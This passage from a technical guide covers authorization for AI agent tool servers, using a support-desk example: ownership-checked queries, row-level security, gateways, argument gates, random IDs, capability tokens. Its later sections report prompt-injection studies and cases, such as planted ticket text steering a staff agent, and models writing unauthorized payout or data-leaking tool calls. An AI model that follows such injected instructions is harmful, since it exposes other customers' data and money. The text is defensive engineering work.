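No row has both number 48211 and owner 17, so the query doesn't return Ben's ticket. A handler could also load the ticket by number and then compare the owner. The developer guide *[BEE-2016] Broken Object Level Authorization (BOLA)* recommends the combined query instead, because developers can't expose the record by forgetting the comparison and nothing can change between the check and the use.

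That second reason matters most for writes. Suppose `close_ticket` confirms that Ana owns ticket 48210, and a moment later a staff member moves the ticket to another account. An update by number alone would close a ticket that is no longer hers. The owner condition belongs in the update too:

```python
changed = db.execute(
    "UPDATE tickets SET status = 'closed' WHERE id = ? AND owner_id = ?",
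    [ticket_id, caller.account_id])
if changed == 0:
    raise NotFound()
```

The last two lines are easy to leave out because a database doesn't treat an update that matches no rows as an error. In the examples in *Row Security Policies*, part of the manual for the open-source database PostgreSQL, an attempt to change someone else's row produces only "UPDATE 0". If the handler ignores that zero and reports success, the model's reply to Ana will say that it closed a ticket that is still open.

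Ownership is rarely the whole rule. If Ben shares ticket 48211 with Ana for reading only, the two operations need different conditions:

```sql
-- tickets that account 17 may read
(owner_id = 17 OR id IN
    (SELECT ticket_id FROM shares WHERE account_id = 17))

-- tickets that account 17 may close
(owner_id = 17)
```

The outer brackets are necessary because SQL evaluates `AND` before `OR`. Without them, a request for ticket 48210 would also return every ticket shared with Ana.

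### Lists, batches and child records

`list_tickets` and `search_tickets` need the same read condition inside the query. If the search fetches the first 20 matches and then removes other people's tickets, Ana may get an empty page even though her own ticket was the twenty-first match. If Ana mentions "the printer ticket" and several tickets fit, the agent may ask her to choose one. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), a paper on agents that query company databases, points out that the permission filter has to run before the user sees the candidates.

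The same paper gives three options for a request that covers both permitted and forbidden data. The agent can reject the request, return the permitted part with an explanation, or ask the user to narrow it. Returning the permitted part works for reads, but a merge needs every ticket. For `merge_tickets([48210, 48211])`, the handler should therefore count how many of the requested tickets Ana may change and refuse the whole call if the count is lower than the number of distinct IDs.

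A comment has no owner column of its own at this desk, so its query has to go through the ticket:

```sql
SELECT c.* FROM comments c
JOIN tickets t ON t.id = c.ticket_id
WHERE c.id = ? AND t.id = ? AND t.owner_id = ?
```

The join confirms that the comment belongs to the ticket the model named.

Joins can also return records that nobody checked. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) examined a hotel-management system in which many hotels share one database. A query correctly limited to one hotel's reservations could still return another hotel's customer records, because a returning guest's booking might point to a record that a different hotel had created. About two fifths of the links between tables crossed from one hotel to another at least once. In the worst link, 15.72% of rows crossed, and every crossing record that the researchers inspected contained a name and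 a telephone number. These proportions come from one company's data, but any system with a shared customer table could have the same problem. Each table in the query that holds customers' data therefore needs its own access condition.

### Five places to put the check

Developers can write these conditions in every tool handler or move them into another layer.

| Place | What it sees | What bypasses it | What happens if someone forgets |
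|---|---|---|---|
| Tool handler | The caller, the arguments and the record | Any other tool or route that reaches the same table | The tool works normally and leaks |
| Shared data-access layer | The caller and every query sent through it | Code that opens its own database connection | In a strict layer, the call crashes |
| Database row rules | Every row, and the identity that the application passes on | Administrator accounts and, usually, the table's owner | No rows if the rules are on but nobody wrote one; every row if nobody turned them on |
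| Central permission service | The relationships that the application has recorded | A handler that never consults it | A forgotten question leaks; a forgotten relationship causes a wrongful refusal |
| Gateway in front of the tools | Login details, tool name and arguments | Any direct route to the backend | A missing rule blocks the tool; a rule that ignores ownership leaks |

Many developers of MCP servers put the check in the handler, if they write one. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) contrasts MCP with Android, where the operating system controls every app's access to sensitive resources. Each MCP server has to supply its own authorization, and some have none. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) includes missing access checks after login among its faults. Remembering every check is difficult because, as Baig and colleagues point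 out, the number of checks grows with the number of tools multiplied by the number of tables, so 12 tools and 5 tables could mean as many as 60 conditions. Automated review helps a little. Semgrep has a rule for the Ruby on Rails web framework that flags record lookups not limited to the current user, though the rule is listed as only medium confidence.

A shared data-access layer can make a missing permission check visible. Baig and colleagues built one that rejects ordinary SQL text with an error and accepts only query objects. The component that builds those objects won't start without the caller's list of permitted hotels. It adds a condition to every query that limits the results to those hotels, or, if the list is empty, adds `1 = 0`, which matches nothing. An automated analysis of the server's code found that every tool using the database went through this layer. However, the layer's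 database account can still read every hotel's records, so a script that opens its own connection with that account bypasses the restriction.

Row rules move the condition into the database. In PostgreSQL, the desk's could look like this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE tickets ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_tickets ON tickets
    USING (owner_id = current_setting('desk.account_id')::int);
```

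If the application sets `desk.account_id` to 17 at the start of Ana's request, even the unsafe handler at the top of this section returns nothing for 48211. But the rules don't apply to superusers, to database accounts with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute or, normally, to the account that owns the table. A small team that uses one database account for everything would therefore get no protection from the policy. `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY` makes the rules apply to the owner too.

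The database also depends on the application to set the right account number. Applications often reuse open connections, and Baig and colleagues warn that a reused connection can still carry the previous caller's identity. Ben's request would then run as Ana's, even if every line of SQL was correct. They avoided this by opening a new connection for each request, which took 638 milliseconds over their remote link. They later concluded that they should reconsider reusing connections and resetting the identity each time. In PostgreSQL, `SET LOCAL` limits the setting to one transaction. The application must also keep model-written SQL off that connection, because such SQL could change the setting.

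A policy that checks sharing rules in the `shares` table can briefly use an old permission. PostgreSQL's manual describes a case where a user reads text that was written after the user lost access to it. The simplest of the manual's several remedies is to lock the permission row while the policy reads it.

A central permission service suits a company whose products share records in complicated ways. Google described the best-known one, Zanzibar, in 2019. According to OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?*, it can check whether a user has a given relation to an object and list the objects of a type to which the user has that relation. `get_ticket` needs the check, and `list_tickets` needs the list. The application has to record the relationship when Ben shares a ticket and remove it when he stops sharing it.

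A gateway has the least information about the record. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced one that intercepts tool calls and applies rules stored outside the agent's code, so a security team can change them without touching the agent. In an example from AWS, the gateway receives a user's ID and login claims, the name of a refund tool, order number 12345 and an amount of 450. The "resource" in the authorization request is the gateway, not the order. A rule could cap the amount or require a particular role, but nothing in the request identifies the order's owner. A developer also can't simply write `order.owner` in the rule, because AWS's *Schema constraints* requires policies to fit a schema generated from the tools' descriptions.

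For the support desk, the best combination is a shared data-access layer with row rules behind it. The layer gives a clear error during development, and the row rules cover code that bypasses it. A gateway is useful for deciding who may call `close_ticket` at all.

### Why a full-power key removes the second barrier

A second layer of checks helps only if it can block requests that the first lets through. Suppose developers forget the handler's check in 1 tool out of 50 and the row rule on 1 table out of 50. If the mistakes are unrelated, about 1 combination of tool and table in 2,500 has neither. If the tools connect with an account that is exempt from the row rules, the figure rises to 1 in 50. Grackle's backend added no second layer of protection because it accepted the tool server's unrestricted key for every request.

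In the hotel system, if code bypasses the check in the query layer, the database returns every hotel's records. Baig and colleagues also designed a version for MySQL, which has no built-in row rules. In that version, the application's account can read only filtered views, not the underlying tables, so the same mistake causes a permission error. They tested this safeguard on a local copy, not in production.

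The stronger version was also faster. For a caller entitled to 20 hotels, the test query took about 10.1 seconds in the form the query layer produces and 1.5 seconds in the form the views use. The researchers traced most of the difference to a missing database index, so the gap may not appear in other systems.

At the support desk, the tools should connect with a database account that the row rules apply to. If the tools call an older API that already checks ownership for browser users, the developers should send it a credential that represents Ana, so that it checks the ticket against her account. An overnight job that needs every ticket can have a separate key, which the chat agent's process never holds.

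### What three agent frameworks check by default

Agent frameworks may not do this checking by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited fixed versions of the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, of LlamaIndex, another framework for building agents, and of the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. By default, none of the three had a check that examines the actual argument values after the model writes a call and before the tool acts, and that refuses the call if anything goes wrong.

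LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all have what Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating, which controls which tools an agent can use. LangChain finds the tool by name, usually validates the form of the arguments and then runs the tool. Developers can attach callbacks, but a callback's return value doesn't reliably stop the call. They can also add human approval, which is off by default. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes the model's arguments to it. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict the available actions and the API key's permissions. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and payment that the model wrote.

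This finding is about defaults, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't present it as a vulnerability in any of the products. Like a web framework, an agent framework has no way to determine who owns ticket 48211, so developers who install one of these frameworks still have to write the record check themselves. The audit excluded any checks Stripe makes on its own remote MCP server. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite the audit as evidence that framework defaults lag behind research designs, but they didn't repeat the audit.

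### How ScopeGate decides

Mellafe Zuvic also built a control called ScopeGate, which examines each call before the tool runs. No model takes part in the decision:

```
decide(tool, arguments, context, policy):
    tool is not in the policy                        -> deny (scope)
    a restricted argument has a value off its list   -> deny (authorization)
    a money tool's amount is not a finite number
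        between 0 and the ceiling                    -> deny (money)
    a required idempotency key is missing            -> deny (idempotency)
    any error along the way                          -> deny
    otherwise                                        -> allow
```

An idempotency key is a unique value that lets a server recognize a repeated request, so that a refund requested twice is paid only once. The operator has to set the policy, and the model must not be able to change it. If the model could add accounts to the approved list, the injected text that corrupted the tool call could also get an account added to the list.

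The demonstration used a fake merchant system and a fixed tool call to change the merchant's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain's normal process ran the call and changed the account. With ScopeGate in front, the same call failed at authorization because the allowlist contained only `acct_MERCHANT_001`.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared attempts to get around the gate | None allowed |
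| 40 rounds with an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal | 29 unauthorized calls, all denied; 9 malformed attempts; 2 harmless calls allowed |
| 10 legitimate calls from two models | None refused |
| 10 payment trials with Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 10 unauthorized payouts attempted, all denied |

Most of the zeros are unsurprising, because an exact comparison with a list of one account rejects every other account. The prepared attempts were more useful for finding a bug in an early version of ScopeGate. That version only refused refunds above a ceiling, so it let through a refund of `NaN` ("not a number", a value software can use for an invalid number), because the test `NaN > ceiling` is false. The current version requires a finite number within the range. The ten legitimate calls are weak evidence that the gate won't obstruct customers, since a gate that refused one legitimate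 call in four would still allow all ten about 6% of the time.

### How often models attempted unauthorized calls

To show that models do write such calls, the paper summarizes a sandbox test in which 27 models read malicious instructions that presented the unauthorized action as a step the user's task required. The 12 cheaper models, which suit high-volume work, attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. The sandbox kept the attempts from having any real effect.

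The wording of the attack had a large effect on how often models attempted the action. In separate paired tests, Mistral Large attempted it in 2.7% of trials when the instruction was crude and in 45.9% when it fitted the task. With the same change in wording, the rate for Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, rose from 32% to 52% in English but fell from 24% to 4% in Spanish, perhaps because the tests ran a compressed version of the model that had to write its tool calls as plain text.

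Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the gap between cheap and flagship models, and some flagships scored high. The grouping is inferred from price and suitability, since companies don't disclose which models they run in production. The paired tests used one author's attacks, delivered in one way, in single-turn conversations. The threefold gap therefore shouldn't be applied to any particular model, but it does suggest that a support desk using a cheap model has more need of a check on the server.

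### Why a list of allowed values does not suit tickets

A merchant may have one or two payout accounts and change them once a year, so someone can type them into a policy file and review every change. This is harder to do for support tickets, because new ones arrive all day and customers share, merge and transfer them.

A bigger problem than the lists' size is that each list belongs to a tool, and ScopeGate's decision procedure doesn't check it against the caller. A list for `get_ticket` that contained both 48210 and 48211 would let Ana read either ticket. A separate list for each customer would solve that, but Mellafe Zuvic requires the policy to stay unchanged during a conversation. The gate would then refuse a ticket that Ana opened mid-conversation and still allow one that Ben had since stopped sharing with her.

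Leaving `ticket_id` without a list is worse, because the procedure checks only the arguments that have lists. It denies tools that the policy doesn't mention, but if a developer adds `get_ticket` to the policy without restricting its arguments, the gate allows every ticket number.

What the desk needs in place of the list is a lookup:

```
payout account:   value is in the operator's list
ticket:           the database says this caller may do this to this ticket, now
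```

The two checks can share a gate if the gate can call a service that looks up tickets. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) describes an agent system that delegates decisions about individual resources to an external web service. That keeps ticket rules out of the agent's code, but someone still has to write the service, and it runs the same query as before.

### BACGuard, an ownership check outside the application

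Ndebugre, who ran the firewall test described earlier, built BACGuard for companies that can't change the application that lacks the check. This proxy inspects each request before it reaches the application and, unlike a firewall, can read the application's database. It verifies the login token to identify the caller, uses the links between tables to find who owns the requested record, and blocks the request if the caller has no right to that record. It derives most of these ownership rules automatically from the database's structure.

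In the same test as the firewall, BACGuard's main version blocked all 150 attacks and none of 810 legitimate requests. The test had few distinct scenarios, so this is stronger evidence that BACGuard is consistent than that it works in varied situations. Ndebugre also tested five other applications, including three real products with published flaws, and BACGuard blocked every attack on them. On a seventh application, not used in development, it blocked five requests for other people's vehicle locations and allowed the owner's request. Across 1,732 simulated legitimate requests, it blocked none, so the rate of wrongful blocks is probably below 0.22%.

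Finding a record's owner was the hard part. When Ndebugre gave the same facts to Open Policy Agent, a standard rule engine, it made the same decisions about incoming requests as BACGuard. Fixed rules settled 88% to 90% of cases. BACGuard used a language model for most of the rest, mainly to detect responses containing other users' data, which rules on incoming requests had missed.

A simple owner rule was also too strict, blocking three of five legitimate requests in a set of invented cases where records were shared. BACGuard avoided this because it read the sharing tables and made no decision when the relationship was unclear.

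BACGuard typically took about a millisecond to make a decision, but when a tenth of the traffic went to the language model, the system's capacity fell from 232 requests per second to 42. Ndebugre's first round of adaptive attacks got past the guard in two ways, with extra slashes in an address and with duplicated parameters. After repairs, 180 further attempts across six applications failed. In its rules-only mode, BACGuard lets through requests to addresses it doesn't recognize, so a newly added route could go unprotected without anyone noticing.

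Ndebugre tested web applications, not agents. At the support desk, BACGuard would work only where requests still carry Ana's identity. If it were placed between the tools and a backend that receives the service credential, every request would appear to come from a single caller with access to everyone's tickets. BACGuard also needs to read the database, which a vendor of rented ticketing software may not permit. Ndebugre suggests replacing the database access with a small service that only reports who owns a record, but leaves this for future work.

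### What a refusal should tell the model

Suppose the desk's server gives these two replies to Ana's agent:

```
ticket 48211 (Ben's)            403 Forbidden
ticket 99999 (never issued)     404 Not Found
```

Ana can't read Ben's ticket, but she has learned that it exists. She could estimate how many tickets the desk handles by trying numbers in order. *[BEE-2016] Broken Object Level Authorization (BOLA)* therefore advises returning "not found" whether a record is missing or belongs to someone else. Sample code from Boot.dev, a site that teaches programming, uses one condition to cover both cases for an order. The combined query does this without extra work, since it matches no row in either case.

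An exception is useful when the user can already read the record. If Ben has shared ticket 48211 with Ana for reading, the agent can tell her that she can view it but not close it. She already knows the ticket exists, so "not found" would only confuse her.

Error messages can reveal records in other ways. PostgreSQL's uniqueness checks ignore row rules to keep data consistent. If customers can give their tickets a reference code that must be unique across the whole desk, Ana can learn from the message "code already in use" that somebody else has that code. Requiring codes to be unique only within each account removes the leak.

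The model also has to decide what to do after a refusal. In KAIJU, Guerin and Guerin hide refusals from the model by making a blocked tool look like one that failed. They are concerned that a model under an attacker's influence could use the reasons for a refusal to refine its next attempt. This is a good argument for hiding the details of a filter that clever wording can defeat. It is a weaker argument for hiding the details of an ownership check, because knowing the rule doesn't make Ana the owner of ticket 48211. In ScopeGate, the attacking model received the reason for every refusal and still got no unauthorized call through, though the test was small, with 29 attempts.

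Complete vagueness has a cost too. When a tool fails in KAIJU, a planning step may try different arguments or another tool. That is sensible after a network fault, but after a refusal it produces a string of pointless calls that look like an attack. The reply should make clear that repeating the call won't help, without disclosing whether the ticket exists:

```json
{
  "isError": true,
  "content": [{
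    "type": "text",
    "text": "No ticket 48211 is available to this customer. Do not try other numbers. Ask the customer to check it."
  }]
}
```

The instruction not to try other numbers reduces the number of calls but doesn't protect any records. The reply should also leave out the owner's name and the ticket's title, because the model might repeat them to Ana. The server can record the real reason in a log that the model can't read.

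## Unguessable IDs and references that carry permission

Ana can guess the ID of ticket 48211 because it comes right after her own. Developers can remove this pattern by giving every ticket a long random ID. Some then let anyone who knows a ticket's ID access it, which is safe only if the IDs are hard to guess and stay secret.

### How long guessing takes

Spree, an open-source platform for online shops, ended up relying on its order numbers in this way. A guest order in Spree has a number and a separate secret token, but GitHub Security Lab (2026) found that a visitor could open a completed guest order with the number alone. The lookup didn't require the token, and the authorization code contained the line `return true if @order.user_id.nil?`, which allows access to any order that has no account. The flaw could reveal guests' names, addresses and phone numbers. Spree published fixes in February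 2026, ten days after the report. Guests could also attach other guests' addresses to their own orders by changing an address ID, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-25758 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

Spree generated its order numbers securely, but by default they had only nine digits, which allows a billion of them. At 100 requests a second, an attacker would need about 116 days to try them all. That is the time it takes to collect every order, though. An attacker who will settle for any order needs much less:

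average guesses per order found = possible IDs ÷ IDs in use

If the shop has a million guest orders, about one random guess in a thousand succeeds. At the same speed, the attacker finds an order every ten seconds, or more than 8,000 a day. Finding one particular customer's order would still take about 58 days on average, so random numbers protect a targeted customer far better than customers as a group.

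The same calculation for other kinds of ID, again at 100 requests a second, gives very different results:

| ID | Possible values | IDs in use (assumed) | Average guesses per hit | Average time per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six digits | 1 million | 100,000 | 10 | 0.1 seconds |
| Nine digits | 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 | 10 seconds |
| 64 random bits | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 million | 1.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 5,800 years |
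| Random UUID (122 random bits) | 5.3 × 10<sup>36</sup> | 1 million | 5.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> years |

A UUID is a standard 128-bit identifier. In the random version, 6 bits mark the format and the other 122 are random. An older version builds the ID from the time and the computer's network address, so an attacker can guess it much more easily, even though it is just as long.

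Random UUIDs also protect against a model's copying errors. One wrong digit in 48210 probably gives the ID of somebody else's ticket, while a UUID with one wrong character almost certainly matches no ticket, so the call fails. However, the model has to copy a long string exactly. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026), which describes servers that depend on the model to carry a session ID from call to call, warns that reliable copying "is not guaranteed".

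### How random IDs leak

GitHub Security Lab points out that an attacker who already has a Spree order number doesn't need to guess it. If knowing an ID is enough to open a record, the ID is in effect a password, but most software doesn't treat it as one.

*Capability URLs*, a draft from the web standards body W3C, lists the places where a secret web address can end up. Servers write it to their logs, and browsers keep it in their history, which they may sync to other devices. A browser may also send it to the next site the user visits, in the `Referer` header, which contains the address the visitor came from. The owner may never notice the leak, because a stranger's request looks the same as a legitimate one.

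*The Silent Spill* (Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues, 2026) searched about 6.1 million public web addresses from web archives, text-sharing sites and the reports of security scanners. Some email systems automatically forward suspicious links to those scanners, so a private link can become public without anyone choosing to share it. The researchers found 12,331 potential exposures, including 26 live password-reset links and 12 contracts or other documents open for electronic signature. When they checked samples by hand, up to 15% of the matches in each category were false alarms. The results show that strangers can obtain long random links without guessing them, but not what share of all secret links leak, because the researchers searched for sites and keywords likely to involve sensitive data.

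An agent makes more copies of an ID. When `list_tickets` returns ticket IDs, they enter the model's context, and the model can write one into a reply, a web search, a stored memory or a comment that Ben can read. The application may also log the arguments of every tool call. Any of these copies could let Ben open Ana's ticket unless an ownership check stops him.

### Names that work in only one conversation

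The server can instead keep the real IDs out of tool arguments and give the model short names. At the support desk, it would work like this:

1. Ana logs in and opens a chat. The server creates an empty map for that chat.
2. The model calls `list_tickets()`. The server looks up the tickets of account 17 and adds them to the map as T1, T2 and T3.
3. The server returns those names and the ticket titles to the model.
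4. The model calls `get_ticket("T2")`. The server finds T2 in the map for Ana's chat and loads the ticket it refers to.

```
Ana's chat             Ben's chat
T1 -> 48210            T1 -> 48211
T2 -> 48195
T3 -> 48102
```

If the model writes `get_ticket("48211")` or `get_ticket("T9")`, the server finds no entry and refuses the call. Ana may still refer to a ticket by its number, so the list can show "48210" as a label beside T1, but the tool doesn't accept the number as an argument. This is a version of the protection OWASP recommended in 2007, when it advised developers not to expose direct references.

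The map is safe only if the query that fills it returns only records the user is allowed to see. If `list_tickets` leaves out the owner condition, the server will assign names to Ben's tickets in Ana's chat and then accept those names. Partly hiding other people's details isn't enough either. In the customer-service tests from *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, a masked list of matching customers still revealed another customer's street name.

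Entries can also go out of date. If Ben shares ticket 48211 with Ana, it may appear in her map as T4, and T4 stays there after he stops sharing it. The handler should therefore run the ownership check on the real ticket number each time. The server also shouldn't reuse names within a chat. If a second call to `list_tickets` sorted the tickets differently and gave the name T1 to a different ticket, a model working from the earlier list would close the wrong one.

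The server should find the map through Ana's login and a chat ID that the application supplies. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* includes sample code that instead finds a conversation's stored data with a `_sessionId` taken from the tool's arguments. If the desk found its maps that way, the model could supply the ID of Ben's chat and get Ben's T1. Developers can't use MCP's own sessions to find the map, because the July 2026 version removed them. According to Model Context Protocol, client programs had never agreed on how long a session lasted. Some started a new one for every tool call, and others kept one until the application closed. Requests can now reach any copy of the server, so all the copies need access to the same maps.

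### Handles that are permission

In the map design, T1 is only a name, and the server looks up which ticket it refers to for Ana. In a capability design, the handle itself carries permission to open the ticket. The server creates a reference that nobody can forge and accepts it from anyone who presents it.

Tyler Close's web-key, which *Mashing with permission* (2008) describes, puts such a reference in an ordinary link. For ticket 48210:

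1. The server generates a random key and stores it with the permission it stands for, "read ticket 48210".
2. The server gives Ana a link ending in `/app/#mhbqcmmva5ja3`. The characters after the `#` are the key.
3. When Ana opens the link, her browser requests only `/app/`, because browsers don't send the part of an address after the `#`. The server returns an empty page containing a script.
4. The script reads the key from the address and sends it to the server in a second, encrypted request.
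5. The server finds the key in its table and returns the ticket. It doesn't ask who sent the request.

Placing the key after the `#` also keeps it out of the `Referer` header. Closing the ticket would require a different key, so Ana could let a colleague read the ticket without letting them close it or giving them her password.

The example key has 64 random bits. The paper estimates that an attacker who sent 1,000 requests a second would need 292 years for an even chance of guessing one of a million keys. The correct figure is about 405 years. At 100,000 requests a second, it would be about four years, so a service that can answer requests that quickly should use longer keys.

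Macaroons are tokens that also carry their own restrictions. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, build them with HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work backwards from the code to the key. The server starts with a secret key, K, and a random value, and uses each result as the key for the next step:

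```
s0 = HMAC(K, random value)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "ticket = 48210")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read")
```

The token contains the random value, the two restrictions and `s2`. To check it, the server repeats the calculation from K, compares the result with `s2`, and tests each restriction against the request. A holder can add a restriction by computing `HMAC(s2, "time < 15:00")`. Removing "operation = read" would require `s1`, which isn't in the token and can't be computed from `s2`.

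A holder can therefore narrow a macaroon without contacting the server. The desk's agent could give a translation agent a token that permits reading one ticket for the next five minutes. *CAPMAS* (2026) uses macaroons this way to pass limited privileges between agents. It also notes that, although a macaroon's privileges can never grow as agents pass it on, the macaroon can't determine which privileges the user's request called for.

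### The argument for joining name and permission

Supporters of capabilities see a missing ownership check as a symptom of letting Ana name a ticket without having permission for it. Another program then has to find the right permission and match it to the name. Habitat Chronicles (2017) quotes Norm Hardy's version of their principle, "don't separate designation from authority".

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, develop the argument with Hardy's compiler, the confused deputy that overwrote its company's billing file. The compiler's permission to write that file was "ambient", meaning that the system applied it automatically to whatever filename the compiler used. If users had to supply a key to the output file instead of its name, nobody without a key to the billing file could have directed the compiler to it. The desk's service credential is also ambient,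 because it works for any ticket number the model writes. If tickets required keys, Ana would have no key to Ben's ticket for the model to pass along. Miller and colleagues add that keys don't help a program that tries every key it holds until one works. An agent backend that retries a refused call with a stronger credential would have the same problem.

In *ACLs don't*, Close goes further and argues that access control lists, which record who may use each resource, cannot produce correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because necessary information is lost as messages pass between them. Close (2009) gave an example on a web standards mailing list. A photo site and a printing site both keep files with the same storage company. To print a photo, the photo site asks the printing site for the address of an empty file, then tells the storage company to copy the photo there.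 A dishonest printing site could reply with the address of another of the user's photos. The storage company would confirm that the photo site may write to that file, and the copy would overwrite the photo already there.

Every access check in this example returns the correct result, but the user still loses a photo. With web-keys, the printing site would have needed to send a key that permits writing to the photo, which it doesn't have.

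Ian Hickson, a leading author of the HTML standard, replied that the photo site was trusting hostile input. Close asked what check it should have made. A web developer could answer that the site should reject any address that belongs to its own photos. Such a check is harder for agents, because their work consists largely of taking details from text that other people wrote. Ben can plant the number 48210 in a shared ticket for the model to copy, but he doesn't have Ana's key for closing that ticket, so he can't plant the key.

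However, Ben could still describe the ticket without its key. If he writes "close this customer's oldest ticket" and the model already has Ana's keys from `list_tickets`, the model can choose the right key for him.

### The case for checking the caller

A correct ownership check is enough to prevent broken object-level authorization. Close's claim about lists concerns exchanges among several parties. Deciding whether Ana may open ticket 48211 is simpler, so the claim gives the desk no reason to replace a check that does this correctly.

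A check also makes it easier to withdraw access. When Ben stops sharing his ticket, the next query reflects the change. Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities can be revoked too, contrary to common belief. The owner can hand out a reference to a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the real object, and later tell the forwarder to stop. That cuts off the recipient and anyone the recipient passed the reference to. Deleting a web-key from the server's table has the same effect. But W3C notes that revoking a shared link removes access for everyone who uses it, so Ben would need a separate link for each person to withdraw access individually.

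Signed tokens are harder to revoke if the server accepts them without looking anything up. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, consider revoking such tokens extremely hard or even impossible, and think a validation service is usually worth the added delay. Birgisson and colleagues suggest tokens that last only seconds, among other remedies. *AgentCap* (2026) signs each token for a particular agent, action and resource, but its gateway still checks on every call whether the token has been revoked, how many uses remain and which agent is presenting it. A desk that already makes a lookup on every call saves little by skipping the ownership query.

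The check also makes auditing easier. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Do capabilities work?* argues that people need to be able to use authorization records to answer questions such as "what can this employee do?" The desk can answer that for Ana by querying its tickets and shares. With web-keys, it can list the keys it issued to her but not who else has copies. With macaroons, it also has no record of the narrower tokens their holders have made.

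### When the model copies a handle into a message

Suppose the agent adds a comment to a ticket that Ana and Ben share, and by mistake includes its reference to Ana's private ticket, 48210. Ben copies the reference into his own chat:

| What Ben copies | What happens when he uses it |
|---|---|
| Ticket number or UUID, with no ownership check | Ana's ticket opens |
| Ticket number or UUID, with an ownership check | The server refuses |
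| T1 from Ana's chat | The server finds Ben's own T1, or nothing |
| Web-key for reading 48210 | Ana's ticket opens |
| Macaroon for reading 48210 | Ana's ticket opens until the token expires |
| Macaroon with the added restriction "account = 17" | The server refuses, because Ben logged in as account 42 |

The references that are safe to copy all work only for certain users. A web-key or an ordinary macaroon works for anyone who has it, which makes it convenient to share but dangerous to put in a model's context.

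Miller and colleagues partly anticipated this. They acknowledge that a capability that is just a string of characters can spread wherever data can, unless the designers add protections. The capability systems they defend mostly keep capabilities separate from data, so a program can't copy one into a text file. A language model's context has no such separation, so the model can repeat a key like any other text.

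In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), a server keeps sensitive data in its own store and gives the model a random reference ID and a short summary. For each ID, the server records who may use it, in which session, until when, and where the data may go. A component outside the model checks these conditions before replacing the ID with the data. In tests, this component rejected all 25 attacks, including requests with the wrong caller or session, and accepted all four legitimate requests.

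The researchers also tested the system with and without the references in 24 attacked scenarios. With the references in place, sensitive data never appeared in messages between agents. When the researchers removed the references but kept the checks on outgoing actions, it appeared in five scenarios. In a larger test of 496 attacked scenarios, the full system leaked data in 16, compared with 466 for an unprotected agent. Fifteen of those 16 leaks were in the agent's final answer. The model still sees the summaries and can repeat them, so the summaries should contain only what the user may know.

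The other remedy is to keep the permission out of the model's context. Subramanian and Sengupta propose a separate program, called a wallet, that holds an agent's tokens and presents them on its behalf. The support desk can use the map for this, so that the model writes only T1 and the server finds both the ticket and any token needed to open it. The handles that MCP servers now give models need the same caution. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that a `basket_id` could become a "magic token with unlimited power", and advises developers to limit, validate and expire such handles.

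A handle that carries permission is most useful for guests, because they have no account for the server to check. Spree's order token was meant for them, but the server had a flaw: it didn't require the token. A shop could email each guest a link containing such a token. When the guest opens a chat from the link, the server verifies the token, adds that one order to the chat's map as T1, and never shows the token to the model.

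## Wrong calls that pass the ownership check

When Ana uses the desk's website, she clicks the buttons herself, so a request sent under her login is usually one she wanted. With an agent, the model chooses the call, and it can choose one that Ana has the right to make but never asked for. A better ownership check won't stop that call, because the check is correct to pass it.

### Three calls the server is right to allow

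```
get_ticket(48210)           Carla may read any customer's ticket    allowed
close_ticket(48195)         Ana owns ticket 48195                   allowed
add_comment(48211, text)    Ana may comment on the shared ticket    allowed
```

Carla, who works at the desk, asked her agent to summarize Ben's ticket, 48211. Ben had planted text in the ticket that steered the agent to Ana's ticket, 48210. If the agent also drafts the reply to Ben, the reply may include Ana's details. Locking Carla's session to one customer would block this call, but some staff work involves several customers.

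Cato Networks (2025) demonstrated this kind of attack on Atlassian's ticketing product, Jira Service Management. An outsider submitted a ticket, and a support engineer's agent followed instructions in it and accessed internal data that the outsider should not have seen. The security company AppOmni found a similar weakness in ServiceNow's agents, which by default run with the privileges of whoever started the conversation rather than those of whoever wrote the planted text. ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended and updated its documentation, according to The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI agents can be tricked* (2025). That reply is fair as a description of the permissions, since the engineer or employee did have access to the data.

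The second call can happen without an attacker. Ana wrote "close the printer ticket, it's working now", but she has two printer tickets, 48210 about blank pages and 48195 about a printer that won't connect. The model picked the wrong one. Costa, Köpf and colleagues note in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that models misread users' intentions and make unnecessary calls even when all the data they read is trustworthy.

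In the third case, Ana asked the agent to answer Ben's question on the ticket they share. The agent read her private ticket for background, which she is allowed to read, and copied her home address from it into the comment. The ownership check covers `ticket_id` but not `text`. Dong and colleagues describe this as a gap between having access to information and being authorized to pass it on. Their test models copied customers' details into tool calls despite a written rule against it. In sessions with any leak, the models leaked an average of 3.25 of the four protected details.

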